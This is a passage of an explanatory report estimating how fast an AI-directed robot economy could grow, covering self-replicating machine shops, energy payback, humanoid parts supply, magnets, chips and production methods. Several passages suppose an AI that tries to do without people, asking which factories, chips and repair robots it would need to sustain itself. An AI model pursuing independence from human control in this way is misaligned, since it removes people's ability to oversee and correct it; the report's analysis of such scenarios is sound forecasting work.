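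Feynman started from an ordinary machine shop, which can make nearly all of its own metal parts. By taking the price of the machines, subtracting the materials and treating the rest as wages, Feynman estimated that one machinist would need about a year to build another shop. A professional machinist thought that was about right. The rest is three adjustments:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about 5 weeks.

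The fifth accounts for size, the quarter for working without sleep or breaks, and the factor of two for the robot being clumsier than a person.

A smaller machine can process its own weight in metal faster because its cutting tool can move through metal at the same speed as a larger machine's. In a machine one-fifth as long, each cut is one-fifth as long and takes a fifth of the time. Stiffness and precision stay the same in proportion to the part. In general, a machine 1/*N* as long processes its own weight in metal in 1/*N* of the time.

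A full-sized shop run by robots would copy itself in 25 weeks, so after two years one shop would have become 16, weighing 100 tons in total. In the same time, one Autofac would have become about a million, weighing 50,000 tons in total.

Some processes don't shrink well. Small electric motors have to be bigger in proportion to the machines they drive, and small ovens lose heat faster. These are minor problems inside the shed, because the motors and the oven take up little of the space. Heat loss also means that a steel mill has to be fairly large, but one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. Feynman guesses that each batch of molten steel should be at least a cubic meter, enough for 100 Autofacs.

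A billion tiny lathes would be of little use in themselves, so Feynman's solution is to do nearly all the reproduction at the smallest size, and only then have the Autofacs build larger versions of themselves, which build larger ones still. This seems right for steel machinery. The change of scale would take months, because full-sized tools work more slowly than tiny ones, but it would happen only once.

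A more serious objection is that Autofacs work mainly in steel. Each new one needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram of electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other parts that Autofacs can't make. A commenter pointed out that the pack's low weight is misleading, since the lightest parts take the most effort to produce. Another, who had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining, said an independent version would also have to make circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and corrosion-resistant coatings, each with its own equipment.

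Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. In the last five weeks, they would need 500 million starter packs. The phone industry, one of the largest makers of small electronics, ships about 120 million phones every five weeks. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, so a billion of them would use 3 terawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power plants generate. Half of that would have to come online in the last five weeks. Feynman suggested that the Autofacs could build windmills but had not worked out what tools and materials that would take.

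Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* describes a general limit on this kind of growth, set by the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If the payback time is *T*, capacity can't grow faster than 1/*T*, even if all the energy goes into building more of the power source, so the doubling time is at least 0.693*T*. Commenters on Forethought's analysis put the payback time of today's solar panels at roughly a year, so an industry powered only by such panels couldn't double in less than about eight months. To double in five weeks, it would need a power source with a payback time of about seven weeks or less.

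The five-week doubling time therefore describes a machine shop that gets its electricity and electronics from the ordinary economy. Growth could continue at that rate for a while, since existing industry could probably make a few million starter packs without much trouble. After that, Autofacs would be like the cheap robots in the two-good economy, and growth would slow to the rate at which chip factories and power plants expand.

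Nobody has built an Autofac, and the commenter from the machining company pointed out that even highly automated machining still needs people. Workers there replaced worn cutting tools once or twice a shift, spent up to an hour readjusting the machines afterward, and sometimes cleared tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman replied that a pair of robot arms could do all this, and that engineers would have to solve each new problem only once for all Autofacs. But the number of Autofacs would double every five weeks, so engineers could keep up only if each one ran into new problems less and less often, which Feynman called "a hope and only a hope".

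### Fruit flies, rats and what they eat

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, uses living organisms to estimate how fast industry could eventually reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable limit for robots.

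They also ask whether the Earth would fill up with robots first. 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots if they were as efficient as the human body, which runs on about 100 watts. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that had been built when they wrote. If manufacturing keeps getting cheaper as production grows, as it has in other industries, the doubling time would fall from one year to a few days by the time there were that many robots on their cautious assumptions, and to a few hours on their middle ones.

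Under the most optimistic assumptions, the doubling time would fall to less than a second, an absurd result that is a good reason not to trust the extrapolation very far. Materials could also run short before energy does. At 80 kg each, 100 trillion robots would weigh about seven times as much as everything people have built so far, not counting the factories that make the robots.

Davidson and Hadshar originally called the animal figures an upper bound on speed, meaning that robots could not double any faster. A commenter on Forethought's analysis objected that they were closer to a lower bound. The commenter argued that there is no reason to think evolution found the fastest possible doubling time, so a superhuman designer should be able to at least match a fly, just as a car's speed isn't limited to a cheetah's. One of the two researchers agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but didn't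 accept "lower bound" either. A fruit fly only has to make more fruit flies, while robots would have to make the machines that make every other machine, and nobody knows whether anything that can do that could double in days.

Some physical evidence suggests that evolution has not reached the limit on how fast organisms can grow. According to Energy Daily, the physicist Jeremy England calculated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium produces almost six times as much heat as the laws of thermodynamics require. Bacteria could therefore grow much faster without breaking those laws. But the calculation does not show how to build a faster-growing bacterium, let alone a faster factory.

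Animals are also a misleading comparison because they don't make their own food. Rats double in six weeks when they are given grain, but a farm and its rats together take much longer. Likewise, an Autofac supplied with steel and chips would double much faster than the Autofac and its suppliers together.

The food problem is clearest in a proposal from the same discussion. A commenter suggested that AI could design insects that multiply like fruit flies and then merge into animal-like robots weighing 100 kg, much as a caterpillar's tissues rearrange themselves into a butterfly. If 1,000 one-milligram insects doubled every two days, there would be enough for 10 billion robots after 100 days. The last doubling would add half a billion tons of insects in two days, but the world's farms harvest only about 16 million tons of grain in that time. One of the Forethought researchers also doubted the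 proposal because no known metamorphosis joins millions of animals into one, and because larger and more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce.

Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better example for those who expect fast growth. Its leaves are solar collectors that it builds itself, and it can double in a couple of days. Another commenter pointed out that this means no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. But duckweed grows that fast only in water that already contains the nutrients it needs, and it produces only more duckweed.

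### Manufacturing with molecules

The fastest versions of all these arguments depend on molecular-scale manufacturing, in which machines too small to see build products from individual molecules or atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the idea to a 1959 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman, Carl Feynman's father, who saw nothing in the laws of physics to rule out moving things atom by atom. He proposed starting with a machine shop that builds a smaller one, which builds a smaller one still. Very small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so they can take in material quickly for their size.

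In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, molecular manufacturing is the last of three phases, after AI-directed human labor and self-reproducing robot factories. Several commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* thought that a superhuman AI would skip the robot factories. One suspected that it would need only one laboratory and a few days to start molecular manufacturing, in which case estimates of robot production would hardly matter. Kokotajlo wouldn't set any upper limit on speed for much the same reason.

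Some molecular manufacturing is possible, because living cells build proteins from instructions in their genes. But cells work in water, with a narrow range of materials, and nobody has built a molecular machine that can make arbitrary products. Critics in the Forethought discussion doubted that a general version is feasible, and argued that there are too many possible designs to search without understanding biology far better than anyone does today. Davidson and Hadshar's limit of days or weeks applies only after a long period of experiments. Until molecular machines could do the work, people or ordinary robots would have to build the laboratories and run those experiments.

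## Whether gears, screws, magnets, batteries and chips would hold production back

Every forecast that relies on ordinary factories also assumes that their suppliers can provide enough parts. A company can convert a car plant to build robots in under a year, but it can't assemble a humanoid without gears for nearly every joint, magnets for every motor and a fairly powerful computer. Some of these parts come from small industries that have never had to supply millions of robots.

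The parts for one humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of that cost, sensors for 10% to 20%, computing for 10% to 15%, and the frame and battery for 5% to 10% each. *Humanoid robots 2026*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, projects that the parts for an advanced model will cost about $11,000 by 2035, including $4,000 for actuators and $1,400 for hands.

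### How an actuator works

An actuator moves one joint. It contains an electric motor, which spins fast but with little force, and usually a reducer, which turns that spin into slow, strong movement. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and in many designs a torque sensor measures how hard the joint is pushing. A circuit board uses these readings to correct the motor's current, often about a thousand times a second.

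A reducer with a ratio of 100:1 makes the joint turn at a hundredth of the motor's speed with, apart from friction, a hundred times its torque (turning force). To hold a 5 kg box at the end of a 60 cm arm, a shoulder needs

5 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.6 m ≈ 29 newton-meters

of torque, not counting the weight of the arm. A small motor that produces half a newton-meter can do that through a 100:1 reducer, but it couldn't come close without one.

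Arms and legs need different gear ratios. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives 50:1 to 160:1 for arms and 5:1 to 10:1 for legs. A high ratio makes an arm stiff and accurate, but it also makes the joint hard to push from outside, because the motor has to spin much faster than the joint moves. This resistance grows with the square of the ratio, so it is 100 times greater at 100:1 than at 10:1. A leg geared like an arm would barely give when its foot hit the floor, and the shock of each step could break its gears.

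Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators in a typical humanoid. McKinsey counts 28 in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its newest hands.

### Reducers and roller screws

In a planetary reducer, a central gear drives several smaller gears that roll around the inside of a toothed ring. The smaller gears share the load, so the design suits heavily loaded joints such as the hips.

A cycloidal reducer has a disc with rounded lobes inside a ring of pins. An off-center shaft pushes the disc around the ring. If the ring has one more pin than the disc has lobes, the disc turns back by one lobe for each turn of the motor, so a disc with 40 lobes gives a ratio of 40:1. Many lobes press on the pins at once, so the reducer withstands shocks well.

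Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic drives, are the most compact. A thin steel cup with teeth on the outside sits in a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. An oval plug inside the cup stretches it so that its teeth mesh with the ring at two opposite points. Each time the motor turns the plug once, the cup slips back by two teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup, the ratio is 200 ÷ 2, or 100:1.

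The cup bends twice with every turn of the motor. At 3,000 turns a minute, the steel must bend more than 700 million times in 2,000 hours of work without cracking. The teeth also have to fit closely, because a tenth of a degree of slack in a shoulder lets a hand 60 cm away move by a millimeter. Makers need special tools and measuring equipment for this, and McKinsey says that customers take a long time to approve a new supplier. Established makers include Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, and Chinese companies such as Leaderdrive are catching up.

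Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a nut. They touch the screw at many more points than the balls in an ordinary ball screw, so they can carry a heavier load in the same space. But all the threads must match closely, or a few of them will take most of the force. McKinsey considers roller screws an even greater supply risk than strain wave reducers, because few companies make them and delivery takes a long time. Designers can avoid roller screws by using rotating actuators at every joint.

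Reducers are expensive as well as hard to make. Pixel Magazine's *O maior problema da IA física é o íman* (2026), a Portuguese article that draws on McKinsey, says reducers make up 30% to 50% of an actuator's cost. Multiplying that by McKinsey's range for actuators gives 12% to 30% of the cost of all the parts, or $4,200 to $10,500 for a humanoid with $35,000 worth of parts.

### How many humanoids today's suppliers could support

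Denain and Rivière estimate a ceiling for each part by dividing the number the world makes each year by the number in one robot. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and their typical humanoid contains six, so

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers would limit production to the same number of robots, since 2 million are made each year and each robot uses four. The table also gives a figure for batteries, assuming each robot carries 2 kWh.

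| Part | Use in a humanoid | Humanoids a year at present supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | heavily loaded joints such as hips | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | joints such as elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | compact joints such as wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | measuring force | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | measuring angles | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | heavy straight-line pushing | 1.5 million |
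| Ball screws | lighter straight-line pushing | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | coordinating motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | driving joints | 4.5 million |
| Batteries | power | 1 billion |

Battery makers produce about 2 billion kWh a year, mostly for other products, and 10 million humanoids would need only 1% of that. Replacement packs would add to demand, because a robot that works around the clock and runs for four hours per charge needs about 2,200 charges a year, enough to wear out many lithium-ion packs. But even replacing the packs in 100 million robots every year would take only a tenth of present output. Cameras, bearings and wiring are similarly plentiful.

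The reducer ceiling is more worrying, partly because other robots use the same parts. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies four planetary reducers in each. They expect current trends to bring output to about 500,000 quadrupeds and 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Together these would need

500,000 × 4 + 200,000 × 6 = 3.2 million

planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world makes now. Industrial arms compete for the other kinds. A typical arm has six axes with a reducer at each, so the 600,000 arms that factories install each year take about 3.6 million. Humanoid makers could outbid arm makers, but their own factories need arms too.

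Production could also exceed this ceiling. Entry-level quadrupeds sell for about $1,600, so the gears in their legs must be cheap, and some companies can evidently make adequate ones in bulk. Designers can substitute one kind of reducer for another. The world makes about 17 million reducers of the three kinds combined a year, and the typical humanoid in this estimate has 22. If any kind could do any job, the ceiling would rise modestly, to about 770,000 humanoids a year, but some joints would have to use strain wave gears that suit them badly.

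The true ceilings for sensors, screws and motors are probably higher than Denain and Rivière's estimates, since they found little public data and expect that they missed some production. But an available part may not suit the robot. McKinsey notes that Agility started with off-the-shelf motors for its Digit robot and had to modify them heavily. Suppliers of linear guides, the rails that some moving parts slide along, have plenty of total capacity, but few of their models are small and durable enough for a humanoid.

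### Dexterous hands

The typical robot in these estimates has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière say that hands as complex as those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. They give about 50 actuators for each hand, while McKinsey gives 50 for both together. McKinsey's count fits the tripling better, because adding 50 reducers to 22 makes 72, or 3.3 times as many. If every finger actuator used a strain wave reducer, the ceiling for that kind would fall from a million humanoids a year to

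12 million ÷ (12 + 50) ≈ 190,000.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because finger reducers are much smaller than the others and suppliers would need different equipment to make them. Many hands also have tendons, cables that run to motors in the forearm, where there is more room. Some designs use fewer motors by having one bend several finger joints at once, which somewhat reduces control.

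Replacing worn-out hands would add to the demand for parts. According to Roland Berger, advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use, so a fleet of a million robots with 50 hand actuators each would need more than 50 million replacement actuators a year. By comparison, building another million humanoids with simple hands would take 22 million reducers.

A two-fingered gripper needs only one actuator, so manufacturers could avoid most of this by giving robots grippers wherever the work allows. Even an AI trying to do without people wouldn't need dexterous hands on every robot. It could put them on a small group of repair robots and use grippers for the rest.

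### How quickly suppliers could expand

Denain and Rivière regard a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 as reasonable minimums, in line with suppliers' current plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock. If capacity had already doubled when the shock came, suppliers would have to multiply it by another 5 to 15 over three years, doubling it every 9 to 16 months. The faster end would be close to the pace at which American fighter production grew in the Second World War.

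Reducers are in some ways easier to make than the hardest industrial products, such as advanced chips. Their tolerances are in micrometers rather than nanometers, and they don't require a clean room. Chinese reducer manufacturers accept low profits and invest heavily, as Chinese firms did in solar panels and batteries. They also work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can change a design much faster than Japanese rivals with scattered suppliers.

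But suppliers won't build plants for orders they may never get. Humanoid makers can't promise large orders until prices fall, and prices won't fall much until suppliers build large plants. A demand shock would solve that problem, but suppliers would still need time. Roland Berger found that most makers of individual parts were still testing products for humanoids and at least one or two years from mass production. The industry is also moving toward cycloidal reducers and a new type of flat motor, which will take one to three years to mature. McKinsey thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale than strain wave ones, but the world makes only a sixth as many today, so the shift could cause a shortage at first.

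The expansion visible so far looks more like the fourfold path than the 30-fold one. The Robot Report notes that Figure says its suppliers can support 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, over four years. That averages 750,000 actuators a year, a small addition to an industry that already makes 17 million reducers. The Robot Report also says GAM Enterprises is to produce a line of reducers for the German company Schaeffler, a sign of new Western supply. McKinsey describes a large automotive supplier that signed actuator deals with three humanoid makers in five months but expects humanoids and other new businesses to bring in at most 10% of its sales in 2035. Companies that expected a robot boom within three years would presumably plan for more.

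Sensor production may be slower to expand than gear production. Torque sensors that measure force in every direction need careful individual calibration, and the few companies that make them have automated little of this work. Car and phone makers hardly use such sensors, so they have no large production lines to convert. Touch sensors for fingers come mostly from start-ups and laboratories, and no design has become standard. Robots could eventually do the calibration, and a company could omit some sensors and estimate force from the motor's current, though less accurately.

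### Magnets

Most robot motors contain strong permanent magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. A humanoid has more than 40 motors and 2 to 4 kg of these magnets, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*. An earlier Argus article, *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025), gives 3.5 to 4 kg. CRU's *The next commodity battleground* gives 1 to 2 kg of rare-earth elements, which fits the higher end of those estimates because rare earths are about 30% of a magnet's weight.

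The world makes enough magnets for far more robots than the gear industry could supply. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that 10 billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's yearly magnet output, so one year's output would be enough for about 54 million humanoids.

Many motors also need dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths that help magnets keep their strength when hot. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, making about 26 million humanoids a year would use as much of these elements as electric cars did in 2025. The cars took about 31% of world supply, so the whole supply would be enough for roughly 84 million humanoids a year. At 10 million a year, robots would take less than a fifth of the world's magnets and about an eighth of its dysprosium and terbium. Such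 large demand from a new industry would raise prices, but physical supply alone wouldn't stop production.

China dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets, with about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a license for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls covering five more rare earths, some processing equipment and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It paused the October measures the next month after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules have stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth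 Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

McKinsey reports that Elon Musk has said magnet shortages affected production of Optimus. The robot's hands have also caused Tesla trouble, and in July 2026 Musk said Optimus was harder to scale than any other product Tesla had made, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from magnets.

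Export controls affect where companies can build robots more than how many the world can build. Chinese makers already ship more than 97% of humanoids and don't need an export license to buy magnets at home. The controls would barely slow an AI with access to Chinese factories, but an AI limited to American factories might have to wait for new mines and refineries.

Manufacturers can also use fewer magnets. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*, an analysis of the Chinese metals market, forecasts that industrial-robot production will rise 15% in 2026 but the industry's magnet use will rise only 9%. That implies about 5% less magnet material per robot, partly because makers fear supply problems. Adamas also mentions iron-nitride magnets and motors that need no permanent magnets. Such motors use more copper and are generally heavier for the same strength, which matters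 more in a walking robot than in a wheeled robot or a machine tool.

Other raw materials look less likely to limit production. CRU estimates that a humanoid contains 4 to 8 kg of copper and 17 to 25 kg of aluminum. At 8 kg of copper each, 10 million robots would need 80,000 tons. S&P Global expects the world to be about 10 million tons short of copper by 2040, so robots at that scale would add less than 1% to the shortage. *Princeton Study Maps Raw Material Risks as Drone and Robot Output Scales* (Oxford, 2026) describes a study, led by Anthony Ku of Princeton University, that compared the needs of drones and robots with present consumption of 18 materials. The study allowed for a 100-fold rise in the output of humanoids and quadrupeds and still projected strain in only a handful of the materials.

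### The cost of doing without Chinese suppliers

SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China. This is a better guide to the cost gap than Bank of America's figures for Chinese and Western humanoids, because the Chinese figure covers only parts, while the Western one covers the full cost of making pilot models in small numbers. Roland Berger reaches a similar figure for critical components, finding that trade restrictions force makers to pay two to three times as much for them. Both China and the United States impose restrictions, and American technology rules could exclude Chinese suppliers from providing 13 of those components.

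At 2.2 times the cost, a $35,000 humanoid would cost $77,000. If it saved its owner $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about three years instead of 17 months. Many employers would wait for a lower price. In a fully automated economy the difference would matter less, because machinery and buildings account for much more of the investment than robots do.

The 2.2 figure probably understates the cost of a complete break with China. SemiAnalysis says American-made components rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials, for which there is no other large-scale source. The Chinese-made Unitree G1, by contrast, contains no American components.

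### Chips inside the robot

A humanoid needs an onboard computer to keep its balance and process its camera images. Most makers use ready-made AI modules, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, and add small control chips of the kind found in cars and industrial machines. McKinsey doesn't expect a shortage of these chips. But they are hard to combine into a fast, reliable system that regulators will certify as safe, because nobody sells a standard control unit for humanoids as suppliers do for cars.

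Robots would need few chips by the chip industry's standards. Phone makers ship more than a billion phones a year, each with an advanced processor, so 10 million robots would need less than 1% as many main processors, though robots may use larger ones. A shortage of a cheap control chip could still stop an assembly line, as it can in a car factory, but such chips don't have to be made in the most advanced plants.

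### Chips in data centers

The chips that train and run large AI models are a more serious concern. A robot can balance itself with its own computer and still rely on a much larger model in a data center to plan its work. Binder assumes that data centers do this thinking, with one server of eight AI chips replacing 130 workers. Since each robot replaces about four workers, one server could direct about 32 robots, and 10 million robots would need about 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million AI chips. Chipmakers already sell several million a year. But the estimate of 2.5 million depends on Binder's very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. If robots needed 100 times as much computing, 10 million of them would need 250 million chips.

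*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, argues that such an increase would take a long time. An advanced plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a fault at one step may not show up until hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers, find the faults, adjust the process and try again, which has taken one to two years for the most advanced chips.

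The engineer imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed and also has capable humanoid robots. The robots wouldn't help much, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced plant except repairs. Better analysis would shorten the search for faults, but wafer processing can't be sped up much. The engineer concludes that advanced chip capacity would grow about 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of five.

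The description of the process is more convincing than the percentages, which the engineer admits are a guess. The 14% baseline reflects how much capacity companies choose to build for the demand they expect, not a physical limit, and a robot boom would give them reason to build many plants at once. Computing power can also grow faster than capacity, because newer chips do more work per wafer.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify a different bottleneck, the supply of skilled people, though they still think a large expansion is plausible over the next decade. This report is concerned with AI that could do the work of chip engineers. Such AI would relieve much of that shortage, but it would not make wafers go through the plant any faster.

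Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, doubts that chips would hold back an automated economy, because chip plants and their equipment are a small part of the capital it would need, even if they cost much more than expected. If plants take a long time to build, companies can build more of them in advance. Binder acknowledges not having studied the question in detail and says a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the model's broader industries.

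The small share of capital means that society could afford many more chip plants, but it doesn't show how soon they would start producing. An industry that doubles every 14 months grows about threefold in two years and 11-fold in four. To keep up, companies would have to start building plants for three to eleven times as many chips as they needed at the time. ASML would need to expand even earlier, and the makers of its lenses and lasers earlier still. That is possible if everyone can see the boom coming, but if it comes as a surprise, new plants won't help for at least two years after companies start building them, however much they spend.

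Binder's reply therefore works better for steady growth than for the first few years, when robots would have to share the existing supply of AI chips with every other use of AI. Whether that matters depends mostly on how much computing a robot needs. If 2.5 million chips can run 10 million robots, chip plants have years to catch up, but if that many robots need 250 million chips, chips would run out well before gears.

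### Which shortages would last

Shortages of reducers, roller screws and sensors would probably delay a robot boom by a year or two. Suppliers need roughly that long to bring a new product into mass production, and designers can use simpler hands or different gears in the meantime. The delay would be longer if suppliers waited for shortages of their own parts before expanding, instead of preparing for the boom. If humanoid output doubled every nine months, makers would reach the limit of sensor supply only a year after the limit of reducer supply, and the limit of motor supply less than a year and a half after that. Three successive delays of a year or more would slow growth much more than one shared delay.

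Magnets could hold back American and European makers for longer, because replacing Chinese refineries takes years and depends as much on politics as on engineering. Worldwide, magnets would limit production only at tens of millions of robots a year.

If the robot industry doubles every year, data-center chips are the most likely lasting limit on its growth. Chip production takes the longest to expand, the chips have no good substitute, and only one company makes a machine essential to producing them. An AI would also need chips to replace its own. Even with enough robots to run the power plants, it could keep going only until its processors wore out, unless it had a working chip industry.

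## Whether AI-directed design and management could shorten doubling times

The estimate that an automated economy could double about once a year assumes that production methods stay as they were in the United States in 2017. Binder doesn't expect that assumption to last. Within a few doublings, AI workers would vastly outnumber human ones and would presumably spend some of their time finding better ways to make things.

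An AI could speed up production by giving workers better instructions, running existing plants better, redesigning robots and factories, or inventing new processes. Giving better instructions requires little more than a phone for each worker, so an AI could start doing it before there are many robots. New processes have to be developed in laboratories and tested in pilot plants before factories can use them.

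### Directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's analysis, expect the first big gain to come from people. Workers would wear a device with a camera and a microphone, and an AI would watch them and advise each one in real time. The same recordings would reveal where a factory loses time. On a complicated project, the AI could follow everyone's progress and keep adjusting the plan. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the total gain by multiplying three factors:

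2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which they round to about 10. People can only work so efficiently, so this gain would come once. Still, a tenfold rise in output is worth 3.3 doublings, or more than three years of growth at one doubling a year.

The factor for better workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one of them, a worker one standard deviation above average produces 1.2 times the average output. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. Only about one worker in 740 is that good, so the estimate assumes that an AI could bring nearly everyone up to that level.

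One critic objected to the bell curve, since the possible gain would be much larger if a few workers were many times better than the rest. Todd replied that measured output usually follows a bell curve, except in fairly elite knowledge work. The factor is more likely to be too high than too low. A great bricklayer differs from an average one partly in strength, stamina and years of practice, which an earpiece can't supply. On an assembly line the conveyor sets the pace, so a faster worker waits longer for the next part.

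Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gains from better-run firms using studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Binder draws a much more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. But management, research, computing and workers' education explain only about a third of the differences between plants. Binder attributes the rest to things like location, pricing and errors in the data, which an AI couldn't fix. On those assumptions, closing the part of the gap that an AI could fix would raise the industry's output by about 12%.

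Davidson and Hadshar use a higher standard than the 90th percentile, which explains some of the difference, but a factor of three still looks too high for plants that keep the same equipment. Good firms also tend to have good workers, so multiplying the two factors counts part of the gain twice.

The last factor of two assumes that office workers take manual jobs once AI does their old ones. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so the switch couldn't double the manual workforce. Many office workers might also prefer to live on unemployment benefits. Subsistence farmers are a larger reserve of labor, but moving them into factories would take time and require high wages and tractors to replace their work in the fields.

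These people would also need materials and machines. Ten times the output takes roughly ten times the steel and a lot more electricity. In Binder's input-output calculation, running every machine 168 hours a week raises the maximum growth rate only 2.3-fold compared with present use. Extra workers could staff night shifts, so part of that gain is available. A one-time rise of two- to threefold therefore seems more likely than tenfold, at least until factories get new equipment. At one doubling a year, that rise would save 12 to 19 months. An AI would be no less dependent on people, because people would be doing the work.

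### Factories without people

In a fully automated economy, an AI could remove everything that factories have only because people work in them. The third part of Binder's technical series estimates how much this and other changes would speed up growth, using only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

Offices account for the largest saving. An automated company would also not need lunches, payroll departments, washrooms or driver's cabs. Binder is more confident about these cuts than about any of the other changes.

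Running every plant as well as the best ones would shorten doubling times only modestly. Binder assumes that half of the gain is saved labor, and robots have already made labor cheap.

Cheaper equipment could matter more. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years would still be running when the economy was a billion times larger, so for nearly all of its working life its output would be a tiny share of the total. Building a less durable machine for less money and replacing it sooner would make more sense. Binder's upper estimates of how far designers could take this are little more than informed guesses, because they come from the AI model Claude, which assessed each type of equipment without any measurements.

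Companies could also use more robots and less specialized machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. At that price, half of all industries would cut the equipment they use per unit of output by more than half. This result comes from studies of how companies respond to small wage changes, and Binder warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

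Older production methods could also save equipment. The maximum growth rate calculated from American input-output tables has more than halved since 1947, the earliest year they cover. Manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more capital per ton of steel. Binder gives the example of a 1947 mill that employs fifty people and a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. If robots do the work, the 1947 mill is the better investment.

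Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough across the decades to compare, and had a program choose the cheapest production method for each from those used in five different years. The program chose methods for heavy industrial materials mostly from the oldest tables and methods for machinery mostly from 1987. The table gives the results if plants run day and night, construction is as fast as the quickest real projects, and permits cause no delay.

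| Changes included | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No facilities or services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus better management, cheaper equipment and more labor-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| No facilities or services for people, plus older methods for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, plus better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

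Binder concludes that the rate is probably between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. The slower end is more believable because it requires only removing things for people and using older methods for products that Binder could compare in tons or kilowatt-hours. For many of the other products, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which are weaker evidence of whether a 1963 method could make what industry needs now.

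These figures also assume that owners reinvest everything. With ordinary saving, the doubling times would be nearly twice as long, at roughly 7 to 15 months. The figures assume fossil fuels as well. In a related calculation without lags, switching to solar power at today's costs lowers the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, so the economy doubles in 17 months instead of seven. Without a cheaper source of clean power, giving up fossil fuels would cancel most or all of the gain from better methods.

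### Experience curves

An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls as its makers gain practice. In many industries, it falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If making robots and factories takes half as much labor, material and machine time, the same industry can build twice as many in a year, which doubles its growth rate.

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of *n*, the number of doublings it takes to halve cost. Hardware industries need 1 to 2.5, chemicals 1 to 10, energy 2 to 10, and the American economy as a whole about 3. They expect robots to need between 1 and 5. With *n* = 3, cost falls by 21% with each doubling.

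Suppose an industry starts with a doubling time of one year and *n* is 3. The first three doublings take three years. Cost has now halved, so the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years.

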